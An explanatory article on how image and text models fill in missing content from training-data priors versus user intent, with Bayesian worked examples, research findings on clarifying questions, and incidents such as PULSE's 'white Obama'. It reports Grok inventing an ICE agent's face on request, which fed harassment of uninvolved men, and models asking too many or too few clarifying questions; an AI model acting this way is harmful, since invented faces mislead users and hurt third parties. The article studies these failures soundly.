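# Training-data defaults and user intent when generative models fill in missing content

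## What it means for a model to fill in missing content

Generative models are programs that produce new images or text after training on very large collections of existing ones. People often use them to complete a picture or passage when they have only part of it. If that part does not determine what is missing, the model tends to fill the gap with whatever was common in its training data. The result may be neither what the user wanted nor what was really there.

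For example, a conference organiser might have a square photograph showing only a speaker's head and shoulders, but need a picture twice as tall for a poster. Photoshop's Generative Expand can extend the photograph. According to Adobe's *Explore beyond the canvas with Generative Expand*, the user drags the crop handles outward, leaves the prompt blank, selects Generate and picks one of the variations. The expanded picture includes a clothed torso generated by the model.

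A model can infer some of the missing content from the photograph. Shoulders have a chest below them, and a pale blue collar probably belongs to a pale blue shirt. But nothing above the crop shows how many buttons the speaker has fastened, or whether there is a jacket, a lanyard or a hand holding a microphone further down. *Deep Portrait Image Completion and Extrapolation* (2018), an early attempt at the task, treated body and clothing differently for this reason. The system first estimated a map of the body's structure, then used it as a guide to fill in the missing region. Clothing varied widely, though constraints such as symmetry still applied.

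How much a model has to invent depends on where the original image ends. T.J. Thomson, a visual communication researcher at RMIT, explained this in comments the university published after an Australian broadcaster expanded a politician's photograph. If a picture runs from head to hips, he said, the tool just extends the dress. If it stops at the neck or mid-torso, the tool has to invent far more, and the results vary more. Sometimes the missing content exists in another file. In the case behind the AI Incident Database's *Incident 820*, someone had cropped a tall portrait to a square for a conference website, and staff who had only the square later expanded it for an advertisement.

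### The tools

Expanding a portrait is one of several completion tasks, which differ in what the user supplies and in who is likely to notice a bad result.

| Task | What the model gets | What is missing | Who usually checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | A picture with a masked region | The contents of the mask | The person retouching the picture |
| Outpainting | A picture and a larger canvas | Everything beyond the old edges | The designer or advertiser |
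| Image-to-image editing | A picture and an instruction | The requested change | The person who gave the instruction |
| Sharpening (super-resolution) | A small or coarse picture | Fine detail | The viewer, rarely with a sharp original to compare |
| Autocomplete | The words typed so far | The next words | The writer, who accepts or ignores them |
| Infilling | Text or code on both sides of a gap | The passage between | The writer or programmer; for code, also the compiler and tests |

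Inpainting, outpainting and super-resolution are closely related image tasks. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, define inpainting as restoring the missing parts of an image while keeping them consistent with the visible regions. Older programs did this with low-level features, such as by matching patches of texture, and often failed on large gaps. Outpainting is the same problem, but the missing region lies outside the original image. Super-resolution can also be seen this way if the known pixels are treated as spread across a larger grid with blanks between them. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, used one method for all three tasks, treating "expand" and "super-resolve" as two more mask shapes.

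Image-to-image editing separates given from missing content less strictly, because the model can redraw parts of the picture the user meant to keep. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, describes edits that start from a prompt, from reference pictures, or from a picture with a mask over the part to replace. With an older model, gpt-image-1, the mask did not guarantee that everything outside it would stay the same. A reply in the developer forum thread *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which describes the mask as only guidance, and explains that the model redraws the whole image, keeping the rest as close to the original as it can. A person's face can therefore be part of the "missing content" even when the user asked only for a new background.

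When a model fills a gap in text, which side of the gap it can use matters most. An ordinary language model works from left to right, so autocomplete depends only on what comes before. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022) added infilling by rearranging the training text. As *Self-Infilling Code Generation* (2023) describes it, a program cuts each document at random into a beginning, a middle and an end, marks the pieces, and moves the middle to the back. The model then practises producing the middle when given both sides. By the time of *Planning-Aware Code Infilling via Horizon-Length Prediction* (2024), most code models used this training, including StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama. The text after a gap can determine much of what belongs in it. For example, if a later line of a program returns a variable called "total", the missing lines should define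 it.

Checking is weakest where completion is a small step in a larger production process. Thomson reported Adobe's position that a human has to oversee its expand features. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* describes a more automatic process, in which Meta expands an advertisement's image to fit more placements once the advertiser opts in. Advertisers are responsible for previewing the result, and Meta does not guarantee that expanded images are accurate. The person previewing may never have seen the full photograph, and the person in it, who knows what they were wearing, is often not involved.

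### How a model comes to have defaults

Training consists of a very large number of small exercises. A language model predicts the next word in a stretch of text. A diffusion image model estimates the random noise that has been added to a picture, so that the noise can be removed. After each exercise, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the next prediction a little closer to the example. At this stage, predictions are judged only by how closely they match the examples. If most of the portraits in the collection show people in dark jackets, a model that tends to produce dark jackets will score better than one that does not.

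Training leaves the model with a prior, which is the set of probabilities it gives to possible contents before it receives any particular context. The context is everything the model receives for a task, such as the visible pixels or words, the prompt and any reference material. Conditioning means steering the model with those inputs without changing its weights. A visible collar and the typed words "navy suit" both condition the completion. Conditioning makes some contents more probable and rules others out, a step that a later section describes formally. A weak context leaves the probabilities close to the prior.

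Lugmayr and colleagues filled in missing parts of pictures using a model that had only learned to make whole ones. The model starts from random noise across the entire canvas. At each step, the program overwrites the known region with the real pixels, plus a matching amount of noise, and the model removes a little noise everywhere else. A single pass produced fillings that matched in texture but made no sense. In one example, the model filled a hole in a picture of a dog with more fur. The researchers got coherent results by repeatedly adding some noise back and redoing the step, which let the filled part and the real part become consistent. All the knowledge of what dogs look like came from the prior, while the visible pixels only constrained the output.

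Because the process starts from random noise, a second run gives a different picture. A default is therefore the content a model supplies most often when the context does not determine what to add, and one odd result is not enough to establish it.

Wang and colleagues describe an alternative to committing to a single answer. A model trained to minimise the squared error of its reconstruction produces the average of all the plausible completions. An average of shirts and jackets is blurry, so a user can at least see that the missing content is uncertain. Current generators instead produce one sharp possibility, which looks much better but gives no visible sign that other completions were possible.

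An experiment with museum objects shows an image model defaulting to common features when it fills in missing parts. In *Analyzing Atypical Local Features in Museum Artifacts using Generative Image Inpainting*, Kinoshita, Kuwata and colleagues (2026) further trained the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 on photographs of drums, masks and kokeshi (Japanese wooden dolls), each time leaving out the objects from one region. They then masked part of an object from the omitted region and had the model fill it in, five times per mask. The results were plausible as dolls or drums but mostly lacked the regional details. Flowers with branches turned into more common floral patterns or stripes, nearly plain bodies sometimes acquired ornaments, and an Indonesian drum with few tension cords got more of them. On a measure of perceptual difference from the original, a doll's body with ordinary stripes scored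 0.43 and one with unusual decoration scored 0.61.

Those scores have two limitations. The researchers point out that larger masks score higher regardless of what they hide. Stable Diffusion's earlier training may also have included dolls from the region the researchers left out. The direction of the errors is still informative, since the replacements tended toward the more common pattern.

### The claim in four premises

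The complaint that a model "fell back on its training data instead of doing what the user wanted" bundles together several statements:

1. The context left several materially different completions open.
2. The model selected among them by learned likelihood.
3. Learned likelihood follows the training data.
4. The user wanted something else.

The complaint applies to a picture or passage only if it meets all four conditions. Each condition can fail independently and needs its own test.

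*Transformer-Based Inpainting for Real-Time 3D Streaming in Sparse Multi-Camera Setups* (2026) calls inpainting "inherently ill-posed, with no single correct solution", and notes that research has moved towards methods that offer several completions. But the possible completions do not always differ materially. A blank wall behind a speaker can be filled in countless ways that differ pixel by pixel, and nobody would care which one appeared. The differences matter more with clothing. *Synthesizing Environment-Specific People in Photographs* (2023) points out that one body may wear many different outfits, so an outline alone gives little information about what to paint inside it. The system in that work supplies a map of body and clothing along with the outline. This provides the missing context, so the model does not have to guess.

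*Meet in the Middle* (2023) defines text infilling as generating a sequence that is "plausible (according to a LM)", where LM stands for language model. This is close to selection by learned likelihood, and it takes account of the user's wishes only through the text already written. Some image systems also involve a second model. A conversational model that calls OpenAI's image tool automatically rewrites the user's prompt first. In OpenAI's example, the rewrite of a request for a cat hugging an otter adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". *Preserving Subject-Clarity in Image Outpainting with Multiscale Wavelet Supervision* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and produces text, to describe a plausible continuation of the subject in a cropped image. In both cases, some of what looks like the image model's default may have come from another model's text.

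The context can also mislead a model. Wang and colleagues studied objects that appear in a filled region without support from the surroundings, and they suggest three causes. Training on randomly masked pictures can teach a model to restore objects that the caption never mentioned. Leftover cues, such as the shadow of an object the user has just removed, can bring the object back. And the generator may give its prior too much weight relative to the user's input or the context. Only the third cause is the mechanism in the complaint, and the three are hard to tell apart from the finished picture alone. The rate of unsupported objects differs greatly between models. On a test set of 2,000 images, human judges counted 274 cases for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 27 for the newer FLUX-Fill.

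In the kokeshi experiment, what the model learned to treat as likely depended on how people had cropped and labelled the training pictures as well as on what the pictures showed. An early version painted a face on the doll wherever the mask was, even on the body, though no training picture showed a face there. The photographs had similar framing, with the face near the centre, and all carried the same caption, so the researchers concluded that the model had tied the words "kokeshi doll" to a face in the middle of the frame. They solved the problem by splitting the pictures into heads and bodies, with a separate caption for each.

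The hardest premise to check is what the user wanted, because a blank prompt gives no indication of it. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, define intent as the fully specified input that the actual input describes only in part. For the prompt "Who won the race?", the intent is the question with the particular race named. For a masked picture, it can be the original picture. This definition makes it possible to calculate with intent, but users of completion tools often want something other than the original. Someone who masks a stranger in a holiday photograph does not want the stranger back. The poster organiser may accept any sober jacket, while the speaker may object to any garment they did not wear.

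### Two failures that look similar

Sometimes the user asks for the harmful content. A person who uploads a photograph and tells a tool to undress its subject leaves little for the model to fill in, and a model that complies does what the user wanted. The problem is the request, and the remedies are refusals, filters and law. The poster case is different because nobody asked for harmful content.

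In other cases, the context determines the answer and the model still gets it wrong. For example, a head-to-hips photograph shows a green dress and the model makes the rest of the dress blue, or a passage names the winner of a race and the model names someone else. More information from the user would not help much in these cases, because the context already contains what the model needs.

Vashurin and colleagues offer evidence that this kind of error can be separated from missing information. They removed the key sentence from some text passages, had a language model generate possible clarifications of each input, and used the amount the answers changed between clarifications as a score for missing information. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this score identified the damaged passages at 0.78 in one set of models, but predicted wrong answers on intact passages at only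 0.56. The uncertainty that remained after clarification identified damaged passages at 0.54 and predicted wrong answers at 0.73. The separation was weaker for photographs. When grey masks covered a tenth of the picture, the missing-information score also predicted wrong answers fairly well, at 0.73 against 0.82 for the remaining uncertainty. The method relies on generated guesses about the missing content, five per input, so its scores for pictures reflect the defaults of the inpainting model that supplied the guesses.

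## Underspecified requests and what users intend

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements from a text prompt, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". For completion tasks in general, a context is underspecified about a detail when at least two completions fit everything the model received but differ in that detail, and the difference matters to someone.

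Whether a missing detail matters depends on what the result is for. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast, which does not specify the food or the wood the table is made of. Most users would not care about the wood, but for a furniture catalogue it probably matters more than the food. The wording is the same in both cases, so the request alone does not show which omissions are important.

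*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) distinguishes omission from ordinary ambiguity in systems that draw a scene from a written description. "The man picked up the bat" is ambiguous because the bat could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "A monkey cutting a cake" has one reading, but it implies a cutting tool without naming it. Descriptions also leave out what Hutchinson and colleagues call unmarked defaults. People rarely mention that the person in a picture is wearing clothes, for example, because viewers expect it. Any description of reasonable length also omits most details of lighting, texture and camera angle, so almost every request for a picture leaves a great deal unspecified.

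### Five kinds of intent

Users who leave the same detail unspecified can want different things. Suppose a conference organiser asks a model to extend a cropped portrait of a speaker, and the model adds a plain navy jacket. Whether that is a good result depends on what the organiser wanted.

| Kind of intent | What the organiser had in mind | Is the navy jacket a good result? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Typed "navy jacket" in the prompt | Yes |
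| Unstated but firm | The speaker never wears suits and would object to one | No, although nothing in the prompt ruled it out |
| Indifferent | Any sober clothing | Yes, and so is a grey cardigan |
| Truth-seeking | What the speaker wore that day | Only by luck, and the picture does not show whether it is right |
| Undecided | Nothing yet | Unclear until the organiser sees it |

M R and colleagues quantify some of this by splitting the user's complete wish into separate details and giving each a weight w between 0 and 1 for its importance. A detail scores c = 1 if the result includes it and c = 0 if not. The user's utility is U = Σwc / Σw, the weighted share of details that came out right. A detail the user is indifferent to has a weight near zero. A firm but unstated wish has a high weight and is missing from the request, so guessing it wrongly lowers utility the most.

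The formula assumes that the user has a complete wish and knows what it contains. A truth-seeking user wants particular content without knowing what it is, and an undecided user has no complete wish to recover. Many requests combine these cases. A person who masks a stranger in a holiday photograph has a stated wish to remove the stranger, but does not care which stretch of beach fills the gap and would be upset if the children's faces changed.

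### Four hard cases

A person who uploads a snapshot and asks for a professional headshot also wants the result to look like them, even if they don't say so. Some researchers include this in their scoring. *Complex-Edit* (2025) gives full marks for identity only if the face, expression and proportions stay unchanged apart from the required edits. *From Plans to Pixels* (2026) likewise deducts marks on its five-point scale for changes beyond what the instruction needs. But "professional" does not specify which changes are needed, so it is unclear how much of the person's appearance may change. A new background and a jacket seem safe. Tidier hair and a more serious expression are arguable, and some people would want smoother skin while others would find it insulting.

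A user who asks a model to "restore" a family photograph with a tear through a grandmother's face may not want an accurate result, even though the word implies it. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026) studied people using an image model to edit their own photographs as a way of remembering, and its title suggests that people can welcome an edited picture that isn't accurate. A grandchild who wants something to frame might be happy with an invented face, while a family historian would consider it a false record. A cousin who later inherits the print may not know which part the model made up.

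The prompt "a CEO at a desk" refers to no particular person, so there is no hidden fact about the CEO to recover. Hutchinson and colleagues discuss a similar prompt, "a boss addressing workers". English does not require the writer to give the boss's gender, and they expect a model to fill in such details from correlations in its training data. A user who needs any picture for a slide may be happy with a man. The usual objection is to the pattern across thousands of pictures, most of which satisfied the person who asked. Classifying requests by user intent cannot capture that objection, because intent describes one user's wish about one result.

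On January 7, 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. Bystanders' video showed the agent wearing a mask. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that X users uploaded images of the agent and asked the chatbot Grok to remove the mask. Grok removed it and filled in the part of the face it had covered. Pictures of the "unmasked" agent then spread, along with the name Steve Grove.

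The name belonged to people who had nothing to do with the shooting. One was Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and told PolitiFact he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly denied his appeal. Another was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which called the episode a "coordinated online disinformation campaign", according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). News organisations, including NPR, identified the agent as a different man. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334* lists the case as alleged harassment and reputational harm to at least two uninvolved men.

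The picture gave a false name a photographic face, but it is uncertain how much this contributed to the misidentification. Tuquero found that the gun-shop owner resembled the invented face. NPR could not establish where the name came from, and the name alone would have been enough to lead people to both men.

The model removed the mask as the user asked, but the output was worthless for the user's purpose, which was to find out who the man was. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details", producing a clear picture that may have no value for identification. Gizmodo considered the result about as useful as a random photograph from the internet. That slightly understates its value, since the visible part of the head rules out many faces, but far too many remain to identify anyone. The circulating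 versions also differed in whether the man was smiling and how he held his phone.

### Policies for an open detail

A developer chooses, deliberately or not, what a model does when a prompt leaves a detail open. For the CEO prompt, suppose that 70% of CEOs are men, and that 70% of users who type it have a man in mind and the rest a woman. These figures are made up, and many real users would not mind either way. The table compares the choices by the share of users who get the picture they had in mind.

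| Policy | Women per 100 pictures | Users who wanted a man | Users who wanted a woman | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical content | 0 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Sample from real-world frequencies | 30 | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Even spread | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four real-world samples to choose from | 30 | 99% | 76% | 92% |

There is a strong argument for filling in the most typical content when a model produces a single picture, because no other method satisfies more users. But the same 30% of users never get what they wanted. The method also turns a 70% majority among real CEOs into 100% of the pictures, so anyone who learned about CEOs from the pictures would be badly misinformed.

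Sampling from real-world frequencies avoids that problem, since a large collection of outputs matches those frequencies. But somebody has to choose which frequencies to use, because the proportion of women among CEOs varies with the country, the year and the size of company. Hutchinson and colleagues make a similar point about details that most people would not consider contested, such as what counts as breakfast or which side of a car the steering wheel is on. Accurate frequencies also reproduce past exclusion in new pictures, and a user who wanted a woman still has only a 30% chance of getting one.

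A model that fills in unspecified traits evenly across groups treats no group as the normal case. This is attractive for invented characters and stock pictures, where there are no facts to get wrong. It fails when the setting determines the facts, as Google found in 2024 with Gemini's pictures of historical people. The developer also has to choose which categories to include, and any list of ethnicities or disabilities is disputable. A developer cannot meet every standard of fairness at once, because some of them conflict mathematically.

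Offering several options does much better in the table, and a pair of pictures chosen to differ in gender would satisfy every user in it. Hutchinson and colleagues call this approach "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out". It especially suits undecided users, because people often find it easier to recognise what they want than to describe it. In practice, someone has to look at the options, which may not happen when an advertising system expands pictures automatically, and a handful of pictures can vary in only a few respects. Four invented faces are no better than one for a truth-seeking user, though differences among them would at least warn the user that they are unreliable.

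The model can also leave the gap open. "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the other approach in Hutchinson and colleagues, keeps the picture as vague as the request by blurring the background, turning a figure away from the viewer or drawing a stick figure. The picture adds no details that the user did not supply, so this is the right policy for the masked agent but a poor one for a poster, because the organiser cannot use a speaker with a blank torso. Some ambiguity also cannot be drawn. An artist illustrating "a cat chasing a mouse on a skateboard" has to decide who is on the skateboard. Hutchinson and colleagues consider a varied set of pictures generally more workable, and suggest combining the two approaches.

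### Asking the user

A conversational model can also ask users what they want. M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the best expected utility after hearing the answer, minus the best expected utility of acting now. In the CEO example, the typical picture satisfies 70% of users and asking would let the model satisfy all of them, so the question is worth 0.3 of a successful picture. It makes sense to ask if the interruption reduces the user's utility by less than that. If 98% of users wanted the same thing, the question would be worth only 0.02, and most people would find it irritating.

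The definition also shows when a clarifying question is useless. The person who wanted the agent unmasked did not know what he looked like, so asking them to describe his face could not have improved the picture. The only useful question would have been about the purpose of the request.

Language models have tended to ask too few clarifying questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who was the president?", for instance, has no answer without a year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, they nearly always did, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made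 them ask even less often. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards answers that human raters find helpful, so models learn not to express uncertainty.

The gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Many of the models also flagged clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their apparent success at detecting ambiguity came from indiscriminate flagging. The instructions for the answering test also called for direct answers, which discourages clarifying questions.

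Telling a model to ask more questions does not solve the problem. In experiments from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models with such prompts either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Knowing when to ask and knowing what to ask turned out to be separate skills, and the researchers trained them with separate rewards. Newer models can ask too much or too little. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with missing instructions. A judge model found excessive questions in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked any, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. Across all models, the rate of asking too little was 26% overall and 48% in trials where the task failed. Poor questions may have caused some of those failures, but harder tasks could also lead to both poor questions and failure.

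A good question must also be one the user can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that, in software tasks, answerable questions tend to be at a suitable technical level and to concern behaviour the user can observe rather than the program's internal state. The same presumably holds for pictures. The poster organiser can say whether the speaker should wear a jacket, but may not know the focal length of the original lens.

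M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions. They started from detailed descriptions of images, removed some of the details and rewrote the rest as ordinary requests. A second model, given the full description, simulated the user and revealed only what the assistant asked about. The assistant's reward depended on how much of the missing detail it recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped participants match a reference picture more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that better questions can save effort, at least for people with a definite target. Because every participant had a picture to match, the study does not show how well the method works for people who have not decided what they want.

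### The case for defaults

When people leave details out of a request, they usually do so on purpose. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. Speakers expect listeners to fill in what is obvious, and they could barely communicate if they had to spell it out every time. M R and colleagues point out that a prompt specifying every object, shadow and texture in an image might have to be on the scale of the pixels themselves. Someone who requests a portrait expects clothes, two ears and a plausible light source, and a model without defaults could not draw it.

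Yang and colleagues measured how well models meet such expectations in text. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and left some out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models still satisfied an omitted requirement more than 98% of the time. For formatting requirements, the figure was 70.7%. Performance fell by as much as 19% as prompts included more requirements, so writing everything down was not a safe alternative.

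OpenAI defends defaults on similar grounds. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, tells them to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid asking trivial questions. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as a "best guess" for when nobody has stated a preference. It adds that defaults let people learn what behaviour to expect and override it when they want something else.

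This defence is right for most details in most requests. A user who dislikes the wood of the breakfast table can ask for another table and lose only a few seconds. But the defence depends on the guess usually being correct, and on the user noticing and bearing the consequences when it is wrong.

Models are much less reliable at guessing requirements that apply only in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. In Yang and colleagues' study, they reliably met just 22.9% of these requirements when the prompt omitted them. When developers move to a new version of a model, performance is also almost twice as likely to drop sharply on requirements the prompt omits as on those it states. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text if the prompt did not ask for it.

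A model's assumptions are harder to notice in pictures than in text. The 2025 Model Spec advises a model that is unsure of the user's intent to make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. A written answer can include the words "assuming you mean the 2014 film", but a finished photograph has no obvious place to record that the model invented a jacket. Even if the tool adds a note, people can share the picture without it.

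A default can also harm someone other than the user. M R and colleagues' formula counts only the utility of the person making the request. It leaves out the speaker on the poster and a man in Missouri who resembles an invented face. A default can therefore be the best choice by that formula and still be unacceptable. Under the 2025 Model Spec, models should consider third parties, and should be cautious in agentic work, where a model takes actions on the user's behalf, when a misunderstanding could cause irreversible harm. A picture of an identifiable person can also do lasting damage once it has spread.

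OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, gives inferred intent a larger role. It argues that as models become more capable, they need to go beyond their specific instructions and understand what people intend, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what the user wants. This could help models respect firm but unstated wishes, for example by leaving a face unretouched if they remember that the user rejected an earlier retouched one.

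The new Spec also limits how far a model may infer what a user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. The model may anticipate what a user would choose on reflection, but should not treat that prediction as the user's choice. When a user is undecided, this favours showing alternatives over choosing one without saying so. Mowshowitz thinks many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

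## How the prior takes over as evidence runs out

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, is the correct way to combine a model's prior with the context. When the context provides only weak evidence, the result stays close to the prior, which the model learned from its training data.

Let x be a possible complete picture and y the visible part. The rule for completion is:

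P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) × P(x)

P(x) is the prior probability of a complete picture x. P(y | x), the likelihood, is the probability of getting the visible part y if x is the complete picture. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible pictures add up to 1, is the posterior P(x | y). For a simple crop, the likelihood is 1 if x matches the visible pixels and 0 if it doesn't, so the posterior rules out every picture that contradicts the visible part and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

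Now suppose the visible part is equally probable whatever is missing. A patch of blank wall, for example, is about as likely to appear behind a person in a suit as behind a person in a T-shirt. The likelihood is then the same for both, so it cancels out in the rescaling and the posterior equals the prior. Returning to the prior here is not in itself a malfunction, because even a perfect model would do it.

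### A worked example

Suppose 20% of the people in a training collection belong to a minority type and 80% to the majority, so the prior odds of the minority are 1 to 4. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the visible part is for a minority person than for a majority person. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds.

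| Likelihood ratio in favour of the minority | Posterior odds | Posterior probability | If the system outputs the likeliest answer | If the system samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 1 to 4 | 20% | Always the majority | Minority in 20% of outputs |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 33% | Always the majority | Minority in 33% |
| 4 | 4 to 4 | 50% | A tie | Minority in 50% |
| 16 | 16 to 4 | 80% | Always the minority | Minority in 80% |

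A system that outputs the likeliest answer shows the minority only when the ratio exceeds 4, even though a ratio of 2 or 3 is already evidence for the minority. If all its inputs are so blurry that the ratio stays below 4, it never shows the minority. A system that samples shows the minority at the posterior rate but, as in the CEO example, is right less often. At a ratio of 2, it is right 56% of the time, compared with 67% for a system that outputs the likeliest answer.

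Image generators usually sample, although guidance settings and reward models can push them towards the most likely content (see the next section). They only approximate Bayes' rule, and how closely depends on how the context enters the calculation.

### Where the context enters

| Method | Where the context enters | Where the prior enters |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion inpainting | At every step, when the program pastes in the visible pixels | At every step, when the model removes noise |
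| Image-to-image editing | In the noisy copy of the source picture at the start, and in the prompt | At every step after the start |
| Next-pixel completion | In every prediction, as the pixels already on the canvas | In the learned probabilities for each next pixel |

RePaint, the inpainting method of Lugmayr and colleagues described earlier, works through 250 noise levels. At each one, the program joins the noised visible pixels to the model's output for the gap:

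new canvas = m × visible + (1 − m) × generated

Here m is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for missing ones. The first term is the context, and the second is the prior, influenced by the visible pixels from the previous level.

The number of missing pixels is a poor guide to how much evidence is missing. Lugmayr and colleagues tested two masks that each hid half of a portrait's pixels. One removed every second row, and the other removed the right half. On a scale of perceptual difference from the original, where 0 means no difference, the completions scored 0.009 with the first mask and 0.165 with the second. A missing row lies between two visible rows that nearly determine it, but the left half of a portrait constrains the right half much less.

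With a mask that left only the central sixteenth of the picture, RePaint scored 0.435. LaMa, an older kind of inpainting model, came closer to the original at 0.342, yet people judged RePaint's picture more realistic in about three-quarters of comparisons. When evidence is scarce, a convincing picture can be quite inaccurate. Lugmayr and colleagues warn that RePaint may also reproduce the gender, age and ethnic biases of its training set. Inpainting can also add things nobody requested. Gebre, Saxena and Tran (2024), in *Fill in the ____ (a diffusion-based image inpainting pipeline)*, give the example of a user who wants to remove a human hand and gets a lizard in its place.

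A model can also fall back on its prior when the evidence is strong. In *Towards Coherent Image Inpainting Using Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2023) covered half of a portrait of a woman with black hair. They filled in the missing half with Blended, a simple method that pastes in the visible pixels at each step but, unlike RePaint, does not add noise back and repeat steps. The model kept producing blond hair throughout the process. The researchers link this to a known bias in CelebA-HQ, the celebrity portrait dataset used to train the model, in which blond hair is associated with women.

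Their own method, CoPaint, gave the woman black hair using the same model. Pasting changes only the visible pixels, so nothing directly adjusts the missing half to match them. CoPaint instead adjusts the noise across the whole canvas, z, to increase this score:

log P(z | visible part) ≈ −½‖z‖² − (1/2ξ²)‖visible pixels − predicted visible pixels‖² + constant

The first term is the prior, which favours typical noise. The second is the likelihood, which penalises mismatches with the visible pixels, severely when ξ is small. In this portrait, the visible half made black hair almost certain, so the blond hair came from poor use of the evidence. One portrait can't show how often this happens, but people who compared completions of half-masked portraits found CoPaint's more coherent. In these votes, the most thorough version of CoPaint led Blended by 72 percentage points but led RePaint by only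 12.

**Edit strength** controls how much of a source picture is kept when a model redraws it. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. The program adds random noise to the source, with more noise at higher strengths. The model then removes the noise, starting from this noisy picture instead of from pure noise. At a strength of 0, the output is the source. At 1, it is a random picture unrelated to the source. At 0.5, the model redraws the whole picture, not half of it, unless the program also protects a region with a mask.

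In Bayesian terms, the noisy copy is the visible part y, and adding noise weakens the evidence. Suppose there are only two candidate pictures. Doubling the noise then divides the average log-likelihood ratio by four, so a source picture that typically favoured the minority by 16 to 1 would favour it by only 2 to 1. In the worked example, this would lower the minority's posterior probability from 80% to 33%, even though the user supplied the same picture. A later section covers how edit strength affects gender and skin tone in practice.

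Meng and colleagues found that higher settings made pictures more realistic but less faithful to the source, and *High-Fidelity Guided Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2022) reports the same trade-off. Settings of 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for turning rough colour strokes into photographs. A blank white source needs a higher setting because no realistic picture is close to it, so the model has to supply nearly everything. Meng and colleagues suggest showing users a result and asking whether the next one should be more faithful or more realistic, then using their answers to narrow down the setting.

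Next-pixel completion works like autocomplete. The model treats a picture as a sequence and multiplies together the probability of each pixel given those before it:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

If a user supplies the top half of a portrait, the program keeps those pixels and has the model draw the rest one at a time. Each new pixel becomes part of the context for the next, so a weak tendency can become a strong one. If a lapel had a 33% chance and the first few pixels happen to form one, the rest of a jacket becomes very likely, even though the user's photograph showed no jacket.

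### The pixelated Obama

In June 2020, a pixelated picture of Barack Obama spread on Twitter beside a sharp face that software had generated from it. The original was still recognisable as Obama, but the generated face was a white man's. Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* identified the software as Face Depixelizer, an online tool that used Duke University's PULSE algorithm. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) described similar results for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

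Many different sharp faces shrink to the same small picture. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, therefore did not try to recover the original face, and searched for any realistic face that fits. In their most extreme test, the input was 16 pixels wide and the output 1,024, so each input pixel had to account for 4,096 output pixels. The search has four steps:

1. Pick a random list of numbers, called a latent code, which the face generator StyleGAN turns into a face.
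2. Shrink the face to the size of the input and measure the difference between the two.
3. Adjust the code slightly to reduce the difference, and repeat for 100 rounds.
4. Accept the face if the remaining difference is small enough.

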